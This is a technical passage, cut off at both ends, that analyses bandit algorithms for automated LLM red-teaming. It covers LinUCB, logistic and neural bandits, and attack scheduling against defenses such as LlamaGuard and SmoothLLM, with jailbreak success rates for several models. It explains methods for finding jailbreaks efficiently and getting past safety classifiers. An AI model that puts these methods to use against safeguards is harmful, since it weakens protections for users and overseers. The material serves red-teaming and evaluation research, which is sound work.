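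This result applies most directly to LinUCB with shared weights, which predicts a mutation's success from its features. The unusual arm could be a variant of role framing that works far better than its description suggests. In a run of 9,036 attempts, √T is about 95, so a pool of 70 mutations is close to the size in the argument.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss of every algorithm, but for k arms this bound stops growing after about k/2 rounds, because an algorithm can ignore the features and try every arm. UCB1 does this, which is practical with 70 mutations but not with trillions of combinations of queries and tactics.

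Separate weights for each mutation keep errors from spreading between mutations, but not between requests. Lattimore and colleagues construct a contextual problem on which unmodified LinUCB fails. In the first half of the run, the contexts are so close to zero that tiny errors in the rewards reverse the sign of both estimated weights. In the second half, the contexts are much larger, and LinUCB predicts about −0.5 for an option worth about 0.5. It never tries that option because the earlier data have shrunk its exploration bonus.

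The same thing can happen with success rates. Suppose a mutation's success rate depends on a feature z as follows.

| z | True rate | Nearest line, 0.26 + 0.3z | Line fitted to z = 0 and z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| 1 | 60% | 56% | −20% |

The true rates are never more than 4 percentage points from a straight line. But if every request so far had z = 0 or z = 0.1, the fitted line can be 80 points too low at z = 1. When the first request with z = 1 arrives, the program may then choose a different mutation, which succeeds only 10% of the time.

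The exploration bonus delays this mistake, because it is large for contexts far from the data. If the other mutation's bonus is negligible and α = 2.63, the program still tries the better mutation at z = 1 unless it has tried that mutation more than 28,000 times at the lower values. With α = 0.5, about 1,700 attempts are enough to cause the mistake. A smaller α often improves results when the linear model is right, but it gives less protection against this kind of mistake. A tester who lowers α should therefore put the requests in random order, so that early attempts cover the whole range of contexts.

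Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB by adding a second bonus,

$$\varepsilon \sum_s \left| x^\top A^{-1} x_s \right|$$

where the sum runs over past attempts. It covers the largest effect that errors of size ε could have on the prediction. The regret still has a term that grows in proportion to n, but the loss per attempt is now limited to the order of ε√(d ln n). The tester has to know ε, and in 2019 Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a similar guarantee when ε is unknown.

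### When a wrong model still picks the right mutation

LinUCB's predictions only have to be accurate enough to rank the mutations. If the best mutation succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 30%, predictions of 60% and 50% are both 20 points off but lead to the right choice. More generally, if no prediction is off by more than e, the mutation with the highest prediction has a success rate at most 2e below that of the best one.

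In the jailbreak pool, a random pick scored about 39 points below the best technique for the target. Errors of up to 19 points in the fitted model's predictions could not make a technique that far behind look better than the best. They could confuse the best technique with one that scores nearly as well, but choosing that one would lower the score only slightly. The fitted model's errors can be much larger than ε, as the example with z shows.

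Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, turn this idea into a guarantee for LinUCB. They allow the linear model to be wrong about an option in proportion to how bad that option is:

$$|f(x) - f_0(x)| \le \rho\,\big(f^* - f_0(x)\big)$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the true expected reward, $f(x)$ is the linear approximation, and $f^*$ is the highest true reward. The model must be exact for the best option, or off by the same constant everywhere if it includes a constant feature. If $\rho$ is small enough, LinUCB's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, as with a correct model.

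"Small enough" turns out to be very strict. Liu and colleagues require ρ to be less than

$$\frac{1}{8d\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1 + T C_b^2 C_w^2/(d\sigma^2)\big)}}$$

where $C_b$ and $C_w$ limit the lengths of the contexts and weights, and σ measures the noise. With ten features, lengths of at most 1, σ = 1/2 and 9,036 attempts, the limit is about 0.0044. For a mutation 50 points worse than the best, the model could then be off by only about 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues remark that LinUCB can tolerate a constant level of error in most practical cases, but their example omits the factor 8d. They conjecture that a different algorithm could cope with any ρ below 1. Their theorem also covers a fixed set of options with one shared model, whereas in red-teaming the best mutation may change with the request.

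Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, allow much larger errors but require the linear fit to rank the best arm first, in whatever proportions the program has tried the arms. Under this condition, LinUCB and a version of epsilon-greedy both have regret of order √T. In one of their examples, two arms have a single feature, with values 3 and 1, and rewards of 20 and 18. If these rewards are read as success rates of 20% and 18%, the best linear model is off by 8.5 percentage points, although the arms are only 2 points apart. But any mix of attempts gives the feature a positive weight, so the first arm's prediction is always three times the second's, and LinUCB always chooses the right arm.

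If the two success rates were swapped, LinUCB would always make the wrong choice, for the same reason. The features have to lead the model to rank the better mutation first, and a tester usually can't know in advance whether they will. Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact test for problems without context. With d features, the test fits the model perfectly to every set of d arms whose features are linearly independent, and checks that each fit ranks the best arm first. With 70 mutations and ten features, there are about 400 billion sets to check, and the test requires knowing the true success rates, which would make the bandit unnecessary. A tester could still run it on a sample of sets, using success rates from an earlier target.

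Banerjee and Gopalan extend the guarantee to contextual bandits, where the ranking has to be right in each context. The example of M and N fails this condition because no linear fit ranks them correctly for all four kinds of request.

### Evidence from jailbreak experiments

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared linear and nonlinear predictors of jailbreak success. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and ran the resulting 10,800 attempts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each attempt, they recorded the target's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute, at the last token of the prompt. They then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from the activations whether the attack would succeed. The linear probe was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the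 activations and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The nonlinear probes were a small transformer and a neural network with eight hidden units.

On data where half the attempts had succeeded, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three targets and at least 70% for the other two. The difference between linear and nonlinear probes was modest, which at first sight suggests that a linear model loses little accuracy.

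The result supports LinUCB less than it seems to. Some attacks worked far better than others. On one target, the median attack succeeded on 26% of prompts and the best on more than 90%. Since the training and test data contained the same attacks, a probe could do well just by identifying the attack. LinUCB is already given the mutation and has to predict which requests it will work on. Overall accuracy doesn't separate these two abilities. It also measures only whether each prediction falls on the right side of 50%, so a probe can score well even if the success rate is far from linear in the features.

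The probes did much worse on attacks left out of their training data. When Kirch and colleagues held out one of the ten most successful attacks at a time, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often below chance. The Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning, was the exception. Nonlinear probes had the same difficulty, so a more flexible model would not have solved the problem. These results are evidence against sharing weights between mutations, at least those from different families, because what predicts success for one attack may not predict it for another.

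Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the targets' behavior, altering the activations in the direction that a probe associated with success or failure and measuring how often the target complied. The network with eight hidden units gave larger and more reliable effects than the linear probe, which they take as evidence that the relevant features are nonlinear. But they added the same vector to every activation with the linear probe, while with the network they adjusted each activation in repeated steps until the prediction had moved by a set amount. Part of the network's advantage may come from this adjustment.

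#### Activations and text features

A tester who can only send prompts and read responses doesn't see activations, so their features describe the text, for instance as categories, word counts or an embedding from a different model. Success could be linear in the target's activations but far from linear in these features, because the target computes its activations through many nonlinear layers. Kirch and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly in later layers, which suggests that this processing makes the outcome easier to predict from the activations.

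Nonlinearity in the target model's activations doesn't tell us whether success is linear in text features either. If the only features are categories, the linearity assumption holds regardless of how the target works internally. Categories may miss most of what matters, which makes the predictions less informative but doesn't bias them.

#### Request type and technique

The best evidence on text features comes from Shukla and colleagues, who found that the advantage of complex requests over simple ones varies widely between techniques, so complexity and technique interact. LinUCB can represent this interaction when each mutation has its own weight for complexity. A model that shares weights across mutations needs added features that multiply complexity by an indicator for each mutation.

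The subject of the request seems to matter less. In the tests on held-out domains, the success rate of randomized weighted majority ranged only from 83.4% for healthcare to 88.4% for finance, so a linear model would probably make only small errors from subject alone, at least for the strong techniques that this rule selects most often. Subject and complexity could still have a larger combined effect.

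*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* describes a program that joins the embedding of the query to the embeddings of the tactics so that its network can learn the interactions its designers expected between them. A linear model with the same input would rank the tactics identically for every query. But the program's gain over random combination doesn't show how much the interactions contributed. The program chooses the query as well as the tactic, so a linear model could also have beaten random combination by picking easy queries and strong tactics.

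LinUCB with separate weights for each mutation assumes that each mutation's success rate is linear in features of the text, and none of these results tests that assumption. Shukla and colleagues leave for future work the related question of whether a simpler model can capture the safety behavior of a complex one. The evidence favors separate weights over shared ones, but it doesn't show how closely a linear model with separate weights fits the actual success rates.

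### Checks on a log of attempts

A tester can look for nonlinearity in the records of a run, starting with a check of *calibration*. The tester groups the attempts by predicted success rate, excluding the exploration bonus, and compares each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. If attempts with predictions near 60% succeed only 40% of the time, while those with predictions near 30% succeed 35% of the time, the true relationship may be curved.

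The log of a LinUCB run can be a misleading test of linearity. The program tends to choose mutations whose success rates it has overestimated, so its predictions for the chosen mutations run high even if the linear model is correct. A fairer test uses attempts for which the program picked the mutation at random. The program could collect these by reserving a tenth of its attempts for random picks.

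Good calibration doesn't rule out interactions. In the example of M and N, M succeeds in 25% of attempts spread evenly across the four kinds of request, exactly as predicted. Breaking the errors down by one feature at a time doesn't reveal the interaction either, because least squares with a constant makes the errors average zero both among requests that have a given yes-or-no feature and among those that don't. Ridge regression comes close to this when data are plentiful. To find interactions, the tester has to break the errors down by combinations of features, or by features that the model leaves out. For M, the observed rate would then be 25 points above the prediction for two kinds of request and 25 points below it for the other two.

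About 25 attempts in each of the four groups would usually be enough to notice a pattern that strong, since a rate of 50% then has a standard error of 10 percentage points. But 136 pairs of features, four groups per pair and 70 mutations give 38,080 groups. A tester who flags every group that is more than two standard errors off will flag about 1,900 by chance. It is better to choose a few plausible pairs in advance, or to pool mutations in the same family, and then confirm any pattern on new requests.

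The judge's errors can also create such patterns. If the judge counts failed attacks as successes more often for one kind of request, the log will show an interaction that the target doesn't have. Before adding a feature, the tester should have people label some responses from the groups that stand out.

A broader check compares the linear model with a flexible one, such as a set of decision trees or a small network, on requests that neither has seen. All attempts on the same request should go into the same data split, or the flexible model can gain an advantage by memorizing requests. For M, the linear model's average squared error would be 0.1875, and a perfect model's would still be 0.125 because success is partly chance.

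Lower prediction error may not lead to better choices, so the tester should also compare the success rates of the mutations that each model recommends. The replay method for tuning α works here too, but 9,036 random picks from 70 mutations give only about 129 matches per model. A success rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a large improvement. Shukla and colleagues' exhaustive results would allow a far more precise comparison without new queries to a target.

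Ghosh and colleagues build a linearity check into their algorithm. For a model with d shared features, the algorithm tries d + 1 arms k times each. It fits a linear model to the first d arms and predicts the reward of the last one. If the prediction and the observed average differ by more than their uncertainty allows, it switches to UCB, which ignores the features. Otherwise it continues with a version of LinUCB.

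They ran the program on search ratings from Yahoo, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear fit to the arms' average ratings had an average error of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.67, against a mean rating of 1.13. Some of that error is probably sampling noise, because each arm's average came from only about 40 ratings. With k = 70, the program correctly switched to UCB, but the test took 3,570 rounds. With k = 10, it had too little data to detect the poor fit, so it kept the linear model and its regret was high.

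With ten features and k = 70, the same test would take 770 attempts in red-teaming. It can detect a model that is wrong for most mutations but will usually miss a single exception. If only one of 70 mutations departs from the linear pattern, there is a 16% chance that it is among the 11 tested. A tester who suspects such exceptions can use the hybrid version of LinUCB, which allows each mutation to have its own constant in addition to the shared weights.

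If the checks reveal a threshold in a numerical feature, splitting that feature into ranges can handle it. Adding the product of two features can handle an interaction between them. A logistic model keeps predictions between 0 and 1, but with the same two features and balanced data it would also predict 25% for M on every request.

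## Logistic and neural reward models

A logistic bandit converts LinUCB's weighted sum into a probability, so its predictions stay between 0 and 1. A neural bandit replaces the weighted sum with a network, which can also learn feature interactions that the tester did not specify. Unlike LinUCB, neither model can be updated exactly.

### The logistic bandit

Filippi, Cappé and colleagues (2010), in *Parametric Bandits*, studied bandits whose expected reward is a known function μ of a linear score. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual choice of μ is the *sigmoid*:

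$$P(r = 1 \mid x) = \mu(x^\top \theta^*), \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A score of 0 means a success rate of 50%, and a score of −4.6 means 1%.

The program estimates the weights by solving

$$\sum_s \big(r_s - \mu(x_s^\top \theta)\big)\, x_s = 0$$

where the sum runs over past attempts. If μ(z) were simply z, this would be ordinary least squares. With the sigmoid there is no closed formula, so the program has to search for the solution, usually going through all past attempts again. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) describes a newer method that uses each result once and needs constant time and memory per update.

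In a logistic model, a penalty on large weights pulls the score towards 0, which corresponds to a success rate of 50%, whereas in LinUCB it pulls the predicted rate itself towards 0. With a constant as the only feature and a penalty of strength 1, the logistic model predicts a rate of 50% for an untried mutation and still predicts 3.4% for one that has failed 100 times in a row. LinUCB predicts 0 in both cases. If most mutations succeed about 1% of the time, the tester can add a fixed offset of −4.6 to the logistic score so that untried mutations start at 1%.

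The algorithm that Filippi and colleagues propose, GLM-UCB, picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\mu(x^\top \hat\theta) + \rho \sqrt{x^\top M^{-1} x}$$

where M is the sum of $xx^\top$ over past attempts. The square root is the same as LinUCB's, apart from the penalty. The main change is in the multiplier ρ, which has to be much larger when some success rates are close to 0 or 1.

### Why rare successes are hard to learn from

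At a success rate of p, the sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01. The slope determines how much information an attempt gives about the score. After 100 attempts at a 50% success rate, the estimated score has a standard error of 0.2. At a 1% success rate, reaching the same standard error takes about 2,500 attempts, because nearly every attempt fails.

An imprecise score does little harm while the success rate stays low. If the true rate is 1%, a score that is too high by 1 gives a prediction of 2.7%. But if the program uses the same weights for a request with a true rate of 50%, the same error gives a prediction of 73%.

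The proof for GLM-UCB assumes the worst combination of slopes. It divides the error in the observed rates by the smallest possible slope to get the error in the score, then multiplies by the largest slope, 0.25, to get back to a rate. If some mutation succeeds only 1% of the time, the slope there is 0.0099, so the bonus grows by a factor of at least 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. Filippi and colleagues found that the proven bonus performed poorly at moderate sample sizes, even in the linear case. In their experiments they used the square root of this factor, which would be about 5 here.

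One of these experiments had 32 arms, each a group of forest plots, and the reward was 1 if a plot drawn from the group had a certain type of tree cover. GLM-UCB had much lower regret over 10,000 rounds than either UCB without features or epsilon-greedy with a logistic model. But the experiment didn't include a linear bandit, so its advantage over UCB may come from the features rather than the sigmoid.

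Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, define κ as 1 divided by the smallest slope. At a success rate of 1%, κ is about 101. They give online advertising as a typical case, where a click rate of 0.1% makes κ about 1,000. They show that κ need not multiply the whole regret bound. The bonus in their second algorithm, Logistic-UCB-2, has one part that uses the slope near the current prediction and another that contains κ but shrinks faster as data accumulate.

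Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020) improved the long-run bound again with the OFULog algorithm in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and κ* is 1 divided by the slope at the best arm.

| Algorithm | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| GLM-UCB | κ d√T |
| Logistic-UCB-1 | √κ d√T |
| Logistic-UCB-2 | d√T + κd² |
| OFULog | d√(T/κ*) + at most κd² |

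Rare success can make the problem easier in the long run. If the best mutation succeeds 1% of the time, the first term of OFULog's bound is about five times smaller than if it succeeds 50% of the time, because choosing a slightly worse mutation loses very few successes when success is rare.

Red-teaming runs may end before this helps. With ten features and κ = 101, the term κd² is 10,100, more than the 9,036 attempts in the jailbreak study's training run. Abeille and colleagues link this early loss to *detrimental* arms, which perform far worse than the best arm and provide little information when tried. If the best arm succeeds more than half the time, their definition covers every arm with a success rate below about 27%. The pool of 70 techniques, where the worst averaged 5%, probably contains several. The early loss can be much smaller than κd² if the program seldom tries detrimental arms.

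Some of these algorithms are also hard to run. Abeille and colleagues call Logistic-UCB-2 impractical because it needs a difficult optimization in each round and a list of constraints that grows during the run. They offer a simplified version of OFULog for finite pools of arms. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) also avoids the difficult optimization, but its method is designed to find a good final policy rather than to collect reward while learning.

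### What the sigmoid fixes

The sigmoid keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but the choice of mutation can still be wrong. In the earlier example, a linear model predicted a 110% success rate for one mutation on advanced requests. A logistic model predicts 95%, which still ranks that mutation above the better one, at 80%.

The sigmoid also lets a feature's effect shrink as the success rate nears 0 or 1. A feature that multiplies the odds by ten raises a success rate of 10% to 53%, but a rate of 0.1% only to 1%. A linear model adds the same number of percentage points in both cases. This difference matters most on well-defended targets, or when mutations of very different strength share weights. Between 20% and 80%, the sigmoid stays within 2 percentage points of a straight line, so a logistic model gains little if most success rates fall in that range. It gains nothing over a linear model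 if the context only records the request's category.

A logistic model still misses interactions between features unless the tester adds the product of the features. In the earlier example of compliance and usefulness, adding the two features' effects on the logistic scale predicts a success rate of 60%, only slightly closer to the true 72% than the 56% predicted on the linear scale.

None of the red-teaming studies discussed so far compares a logistic bandit with LinUCB.

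### Neural bandits

A neural network can learn interactions from the original features. Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, introduced NeuralUCB, which scores each arm by

$$f(x;\theta) + \gamma \sqrt{g(x;\theta)^\top Z^{-1} g(x;\theta)/m}$$

Here f is the network's prediction, θ contains all its weights and m is the number of units in each hidden layer. The gradient g measures how fast the prediction changes with each weight. In a linear model, the prediction is $x^\top\theta$ and its gradient is x, so the formula has the same form as LinUCB's.

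| Part | LinUCB | NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | $x^\top \hat\theta$ | $f(x;\theta)$ |
| Vector in the bonus | $x$ | $g(x;\theta)/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Matrix | $I + \sum xx^\top$ | $\lambda I + \sum gg^\top/m$ |
| Multiplier | α | γ |
| Fitting the weights | exact solution | repeated gradient steps |
| Size of the matrix | features × features | weights × weights |

Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the gradients from the untrained network as fixed features. They describe it as LinUCB with random features. The full version did better, which suggests that letting the features change during training helped.

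*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same gradients but replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each arm, it draws a value from a normal distribution centered on the network's prediction, with a spread set by the gradient term, and picks the arm with the highest value. When rewards arrived in batches, this method lost less reward than NeuralUCB, which is useful to a tester who sends many attempts in parallel.

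Both methods have regret bounds of order √T, but these are proven only for extremely wide networks. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires a width of at least the order of T⁶K⁶. With T = 10,000 rounds and K = 500 options per round, that is more than 10⁴⁰ units, whereas their experiments used 100. They acknowledge the gap and attribute it to the current theory of neural networks.

Another obstacle is the large matrix, which is often infeasible to invert for complex networks, according to *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023). Zhang and colleagues keep only the matrix's diagonal. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) computes the bonus as LinUCB does, using the outputs of the last hidden layer as features.

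Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a linear UCB rule on six classification datasets. Each class was an arm, and the program got a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class. The table gives the number of mistakes in 10,000 rounds, or in 8,124 rounds for Mushroom.

| Dataset | Linear UCB | NeuralUCB | Neural Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,098 | 2,062 | 2,093 |
| Covertype | 3,223 | 3,012 | 2,999 |
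| Magic | 2,604 | 2,033 | 2,037 |
| MNIST | 2,544 | 2,072 | 1,583 |
| Mushroom | 563 | 160 | 115 |
| Shuttle | 967 | 339 | 232 |

A network's advantage ranges from almost nothing on Adult to about 80% fewer mistakes on Mushroom. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers tried 20 combinations of settings for the neural methods and three for the linear one. The exploration method also mattered, since a network with epsilon-greedy made more mistakes than linear UCB on Adult and Covertype.

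The artificial tests by Zhou and colleagues are less informative about jailbreaks. LinUCB failed on them because all three reward functions give the same value for x and −x. The best linear fit to such a function is flat, so LinUCB could not learn which choices give higher rewards.

### Adaptive Instruction Composition

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* uses Neural Thompson sampling to choose both a harmful query and a tactic for disguising it. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations. It represents each query and each tactic by ten numbers, compressed from a text embedding, and feeds the resulting 20 numbers to a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 2,201 weights. An attacker model turns the chosen combination into a prompt, the target responds, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, returns the reward. The program then updates the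 network with one gradient step. It never reuses a successful combination, but it may pair the same query with another tactic.

The researchers ran an exploratory and an exploitative setting, which differ in λ. The variance of each draw is $\lambda g^\top U^{-1} g$, where U is the matrix of past gradients and starts at λI. λ cancels out at first, so both settings start with the same uncertainty. After one attempt with a gradient of length 1, the standard deviation for the same combination falls from 1 to 0.71 if λ = 1, and to 0.10 if λ = 0.01. The exploitative setting, which has the smaller λ, therefore stops exploring familiar combinations much sooner.

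The baseline is WildTeaming, an earlier method that combines queries and tactics at random. The queries and tactics used here also come from WildTeaming. Each run had 10,000 trials, and the table gives the success rate per attempt.

| Target | Random | Exploratory | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

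On Llama 3 70B, the exploitative setting succeeded five times as often as random combination. Its advantage was much smaller in the number of different queries that succeeded at least once.

| Target | Random | Exploratory | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

By this measure, the exploitative setting beat random combination by only 22% on Llama 3 70B and by about 8% on the other two targets. The exploratory setting found more distinct queries on all three. It is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know which requests get through, despite its lower success rate.

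The search also narrowed over time in the exploitative setting. On Mistral 7B, the average cosine similarity between successful queries rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 in the last segment, while it stayed near 0.15 in the exploratory setting. Using three tactics per prompt partly offset this narrowing. The exploitative setting then produced 3,663 distinct queries on Mistral 7B and 2,725 on Llama 3.3 70B, far more than with one tactic, though its success rate was lower.

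#### Transfer between targets

The researchers also trained the program on one target and ran it on another for 5,000 trials without further learning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Exploratory | Exploitative | Random on the tested target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 18.4% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | 31.2% | 55.5% | 25.2% |

Training on one target clearly helped the program on the other. The paper reports that the exploitative program trained on Llama 3 kept 98% of its performance on Mistral, with a success rate of 55.5% compared with 56.7% from training on Mistral directly. But the 56.7% includes the early trials, when the program had learned little. In a separate run on Mistral with λ = 0.01, the program reached about 78% by the end. The transferred program's success rate is almost a third lower than that.

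The trained program also got Mistral 7B to comply with 100% of HarmBench requests and Llama 3 70B with 93.4%, but with up to 150 attempts at each request.

#### The choice of embedding

The program learned faster on Mistral 7B with embeddings from Sentence-BERT than with those from BERT. Sentence-BERT is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the program learns more about related queries from a success with one query. Representing each text with ten numbers also worked better than using 50.

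These results may help explain why LinUCB scored poorly in the jailbreak comparison by Shukla and colleagues. That comparison also used ten numbers as features but produced them by random projection, while *Adaptive Instruction Composition* used UMAP, which is designed to keep similar texts close together. Better features might have helped LinUCB too.

### Does the gain come from the network?

The comparison with random choice doesn't isolate the network's contribution. The paper's additional experiments vary the exploration rule, the embeddings, the number of candidates and the depth of the network, but none replaces the network with a linear model. Adding a second hidden layer didn't improve results, and UCB worked about as well as Thompson sampling.

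The exploitative program's successes were concentrated in medical and health-related topics, which suggests that it gained much of its advantage by picking easy queries, something a linear model could also have done. The reward may have encouraged this. The judge receives the mutated prompt and the response. A filter removed prompts that had drifted off topic, but the researchers did not use WildTeaming's filter for low-risk prompts. The program could therefore have earned rewards from relatively harmless prompts whose answers the judge still flagged.

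The simplest test would run LinUCB with shared weights on the same 20 numbers and a constant, 21 weights in total. This could be unfair to LinUCB, because UMAP may place the queries that work anywhere on its map, and a linear function of the coordinates can't single out a region in the middle. A fairer test would group similar texts in advance, as Li and colleagues did with Yahoo's visitors. With 14 groups of queries and 9 groups of tactics, about as many as the researchers found among the exploratory program's successes, LinUCB would need 126 weights to give every pair of groups its own success rate, and interactions between groups would then cause no error.

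In 10,000 trials, this version would have about 79 attempts per weight, compared with 4.5 for the network. Counting weights overstates how much data the network needs, because its weights don't vary independently. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that depends on an *effective dimension*, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. Still, the network has to learn both the groups and their success rates from the same rewards, while LinUCB would be given the groups.

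#### Exact and approximate uncertainty

The diagonal approximation can make a neural bandit overconfident about combinations of features it has never tried. Suppose all 100 attempts with a mutation used requests that were both long and technical. These attempts don't separate the effects of the two features. For a request that is long but not technical, LinUCB with these two features and no constant has a square-root term of 0.71. With only the diagonal of its matrix, the term would be 0.10, as if the program had already tried the mutation on 100 such requests. The bonus would be about seven times too small for the kind of request that could separate the two effects.

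The exact calculation looks feasible for a network of this size, although *Adaptive Instruction Composition* describes it as prohibitive. With 2,201 weights, the full matrix has 4.8 million entries, so scoring 500 candidates would take roughly 2.4 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in about a second. By comparison, the runs took 10 to 12 hours, or about four seconds per trial.

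Even the full matrix would be approximate, because it sums gradients from earlier versions of the network, which become outdated as the weights change. LinUCB's contexts stay the same, so its matrix always describes the current model. LinUCB's weights are also the exact solution for all the data so far, while the network's weights depend on the random starting point and the number of gradient steps.

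The network's output can also fall outside the range 0 to 1, because the researchers trained it on squared error without a final sigmoid. A tester could add a sigmoid, but would then need a different formula for the uncertainty.

Random combination produced 876 successes to learn from even on the hardest of the three targets, which date from 2023 and 2024. On a better-defended target, long runs of zero rewards could leave a neural network with as little to learn from as LinUCB.

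## Changing targets, old rankings and prompts altered by earlier mutations

LinUCB treats each mutation's weights as constant. This assumption fails from the start if the program relies on results from another target or defense, or during the run if the target changes. Even if the target stays the same, a mutation can work differently on a prompt that earlier mutations have altered.

### Old rankings under new conditions

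*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tests how well attack success rates measured on one set of requests apply to another. The researchers measured the success rates of 30 attacks on 50 requests, apparently on each target without any added defense. They then ran the attacks on 100 requests from a different benchmark. The program could make up to five attempts per request. It fixed the ranking of attacks for each request before the first attempt, so a failure could change it only for later requests.

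The static rule ranks attacks by their old success rates. Thompson sampling starts from the same rates and updates them after each request. The third rule uses a language model, GPT-4o, which reads the request, the old success rates, and descriptions of the attacks and the target, then ranks the attacks. The fourth rule uses feedback to adjust GPT-4o's ranking. The table gives Success@1 and Success@5 in percent.

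| Target and defense | Static | Thompson sampling | Selector | Selector with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 59 / 90 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 39 / 79 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 31 / 67 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27 / 54 | 27.6 / 55 |
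| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 5 / 28 | 14 / 34.6 |

Thompson sampling raised Success@1 from 36% to 43.2% on undefended GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 59% to 49.8% on Gemma-4-26B. The old ranking was already good for Gemma-4-26B, so trying other attacks led to fewer successes.

The researchers' settings made this loss larger than necessary. The old rates came from 50 requests but counted as only five attempts. Suppose one attack had an old success rate of 59% and another 39%. With the history weighted as five attempts, Thompson sampling ranks the weaker attack above the stronger one in more than a quarter of its draws. If all 50 counted, this would happen in about 2% of draws. But giving the history more weight also makes the program slower to correct for it when it is wrong.

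The static ranking, which was based on past results, fell from 77% to 19% Success@5 when the researchers added LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens prompts and responses. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. With five attempts per request, a static ranking never tries the seventh attack. Its Success@3 was also 19%, so the fourth and fifth attacks added no successes.

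A defense can change the ranking of attacks if it reduces their success rates by different factors. With a classifier in front of the target, an attack has to get a harmful answer from the target and also get past the classifier. If one attack succeeds on 60% of requests without the classifier, and the classifier lets through a tenth of those successes, its success rate falls to 6%. Another attack that succeeds on 30% of requests and gets half of those successes past the classifier falls only to 15%, so it now ranks higher.

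The selector raised Success@1 from 12% to 31% without any feedback against Backtranslation, a defense that infers from a response what the user was really asking for. The selector's prompt described the target but not the defense, so GPT-4o had no information about which attacks the defense would stop. The static ranking's Success@3 was 50%, so its second and third attacks still worked well, and the selector may simply have moved one of them to the top. Its instructions also called for different kinds of attack near the top, which protects against a defense that stops one kind.

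Anthropic's tests of its own defenses show that individual prompts go stale too. The company's red-teaming system, Anvil, uses Claude models to search for jailbreaks. Some of the tests covered classifiers that stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, the share of a fixed set of attacks that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4% over successive versions. A tester who only replayed those attacks would have concluded that the problem was almost solved, but an adaptive search still got through. On Claude Opus 5.5, the number of requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

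### Starting without old results

The researchers also ran the four rules without historical success rates. The table again shows Success@1 and Success@5 as percentages for targets without added defenses.

| Target | Random order | Thompson sampling | Selector | Selector with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 / 83 | 78 / 96 | 47 / 96 | 47 / 97 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 / 74 | 47 / 80 | 34 / 82 | 50 / 82 |
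| GPT-5.2 | 5 / 19 | 40 / 64 | 20 / 55 | 32 / 61 |

Starting without old rates lowered Thompson sampling's Success@1 on GPT-5.2 only slightly, from 43.2% to 40%. Success@5 fell more, from 77.6% to 64%, probably because there was time to find a good first choice but not to rank the next four.

The random order is a weak baseline. Its Success@3 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 72%. If each request had its own random order, the attack at each position would succeed roughly 15% of the time, and three attempts could succeed on no more than about 45% of requests. The researchers therefore seem to have used one random order for every request, which would make these figures depend heavily on which attacks came first.

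The selector with feedback did no better at Success@1 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro than the selector alone, and the formula for combining them explains why. The attack that the selector ranks first gets 30 points, the next gets 29, and so on down to 1. The program then adds

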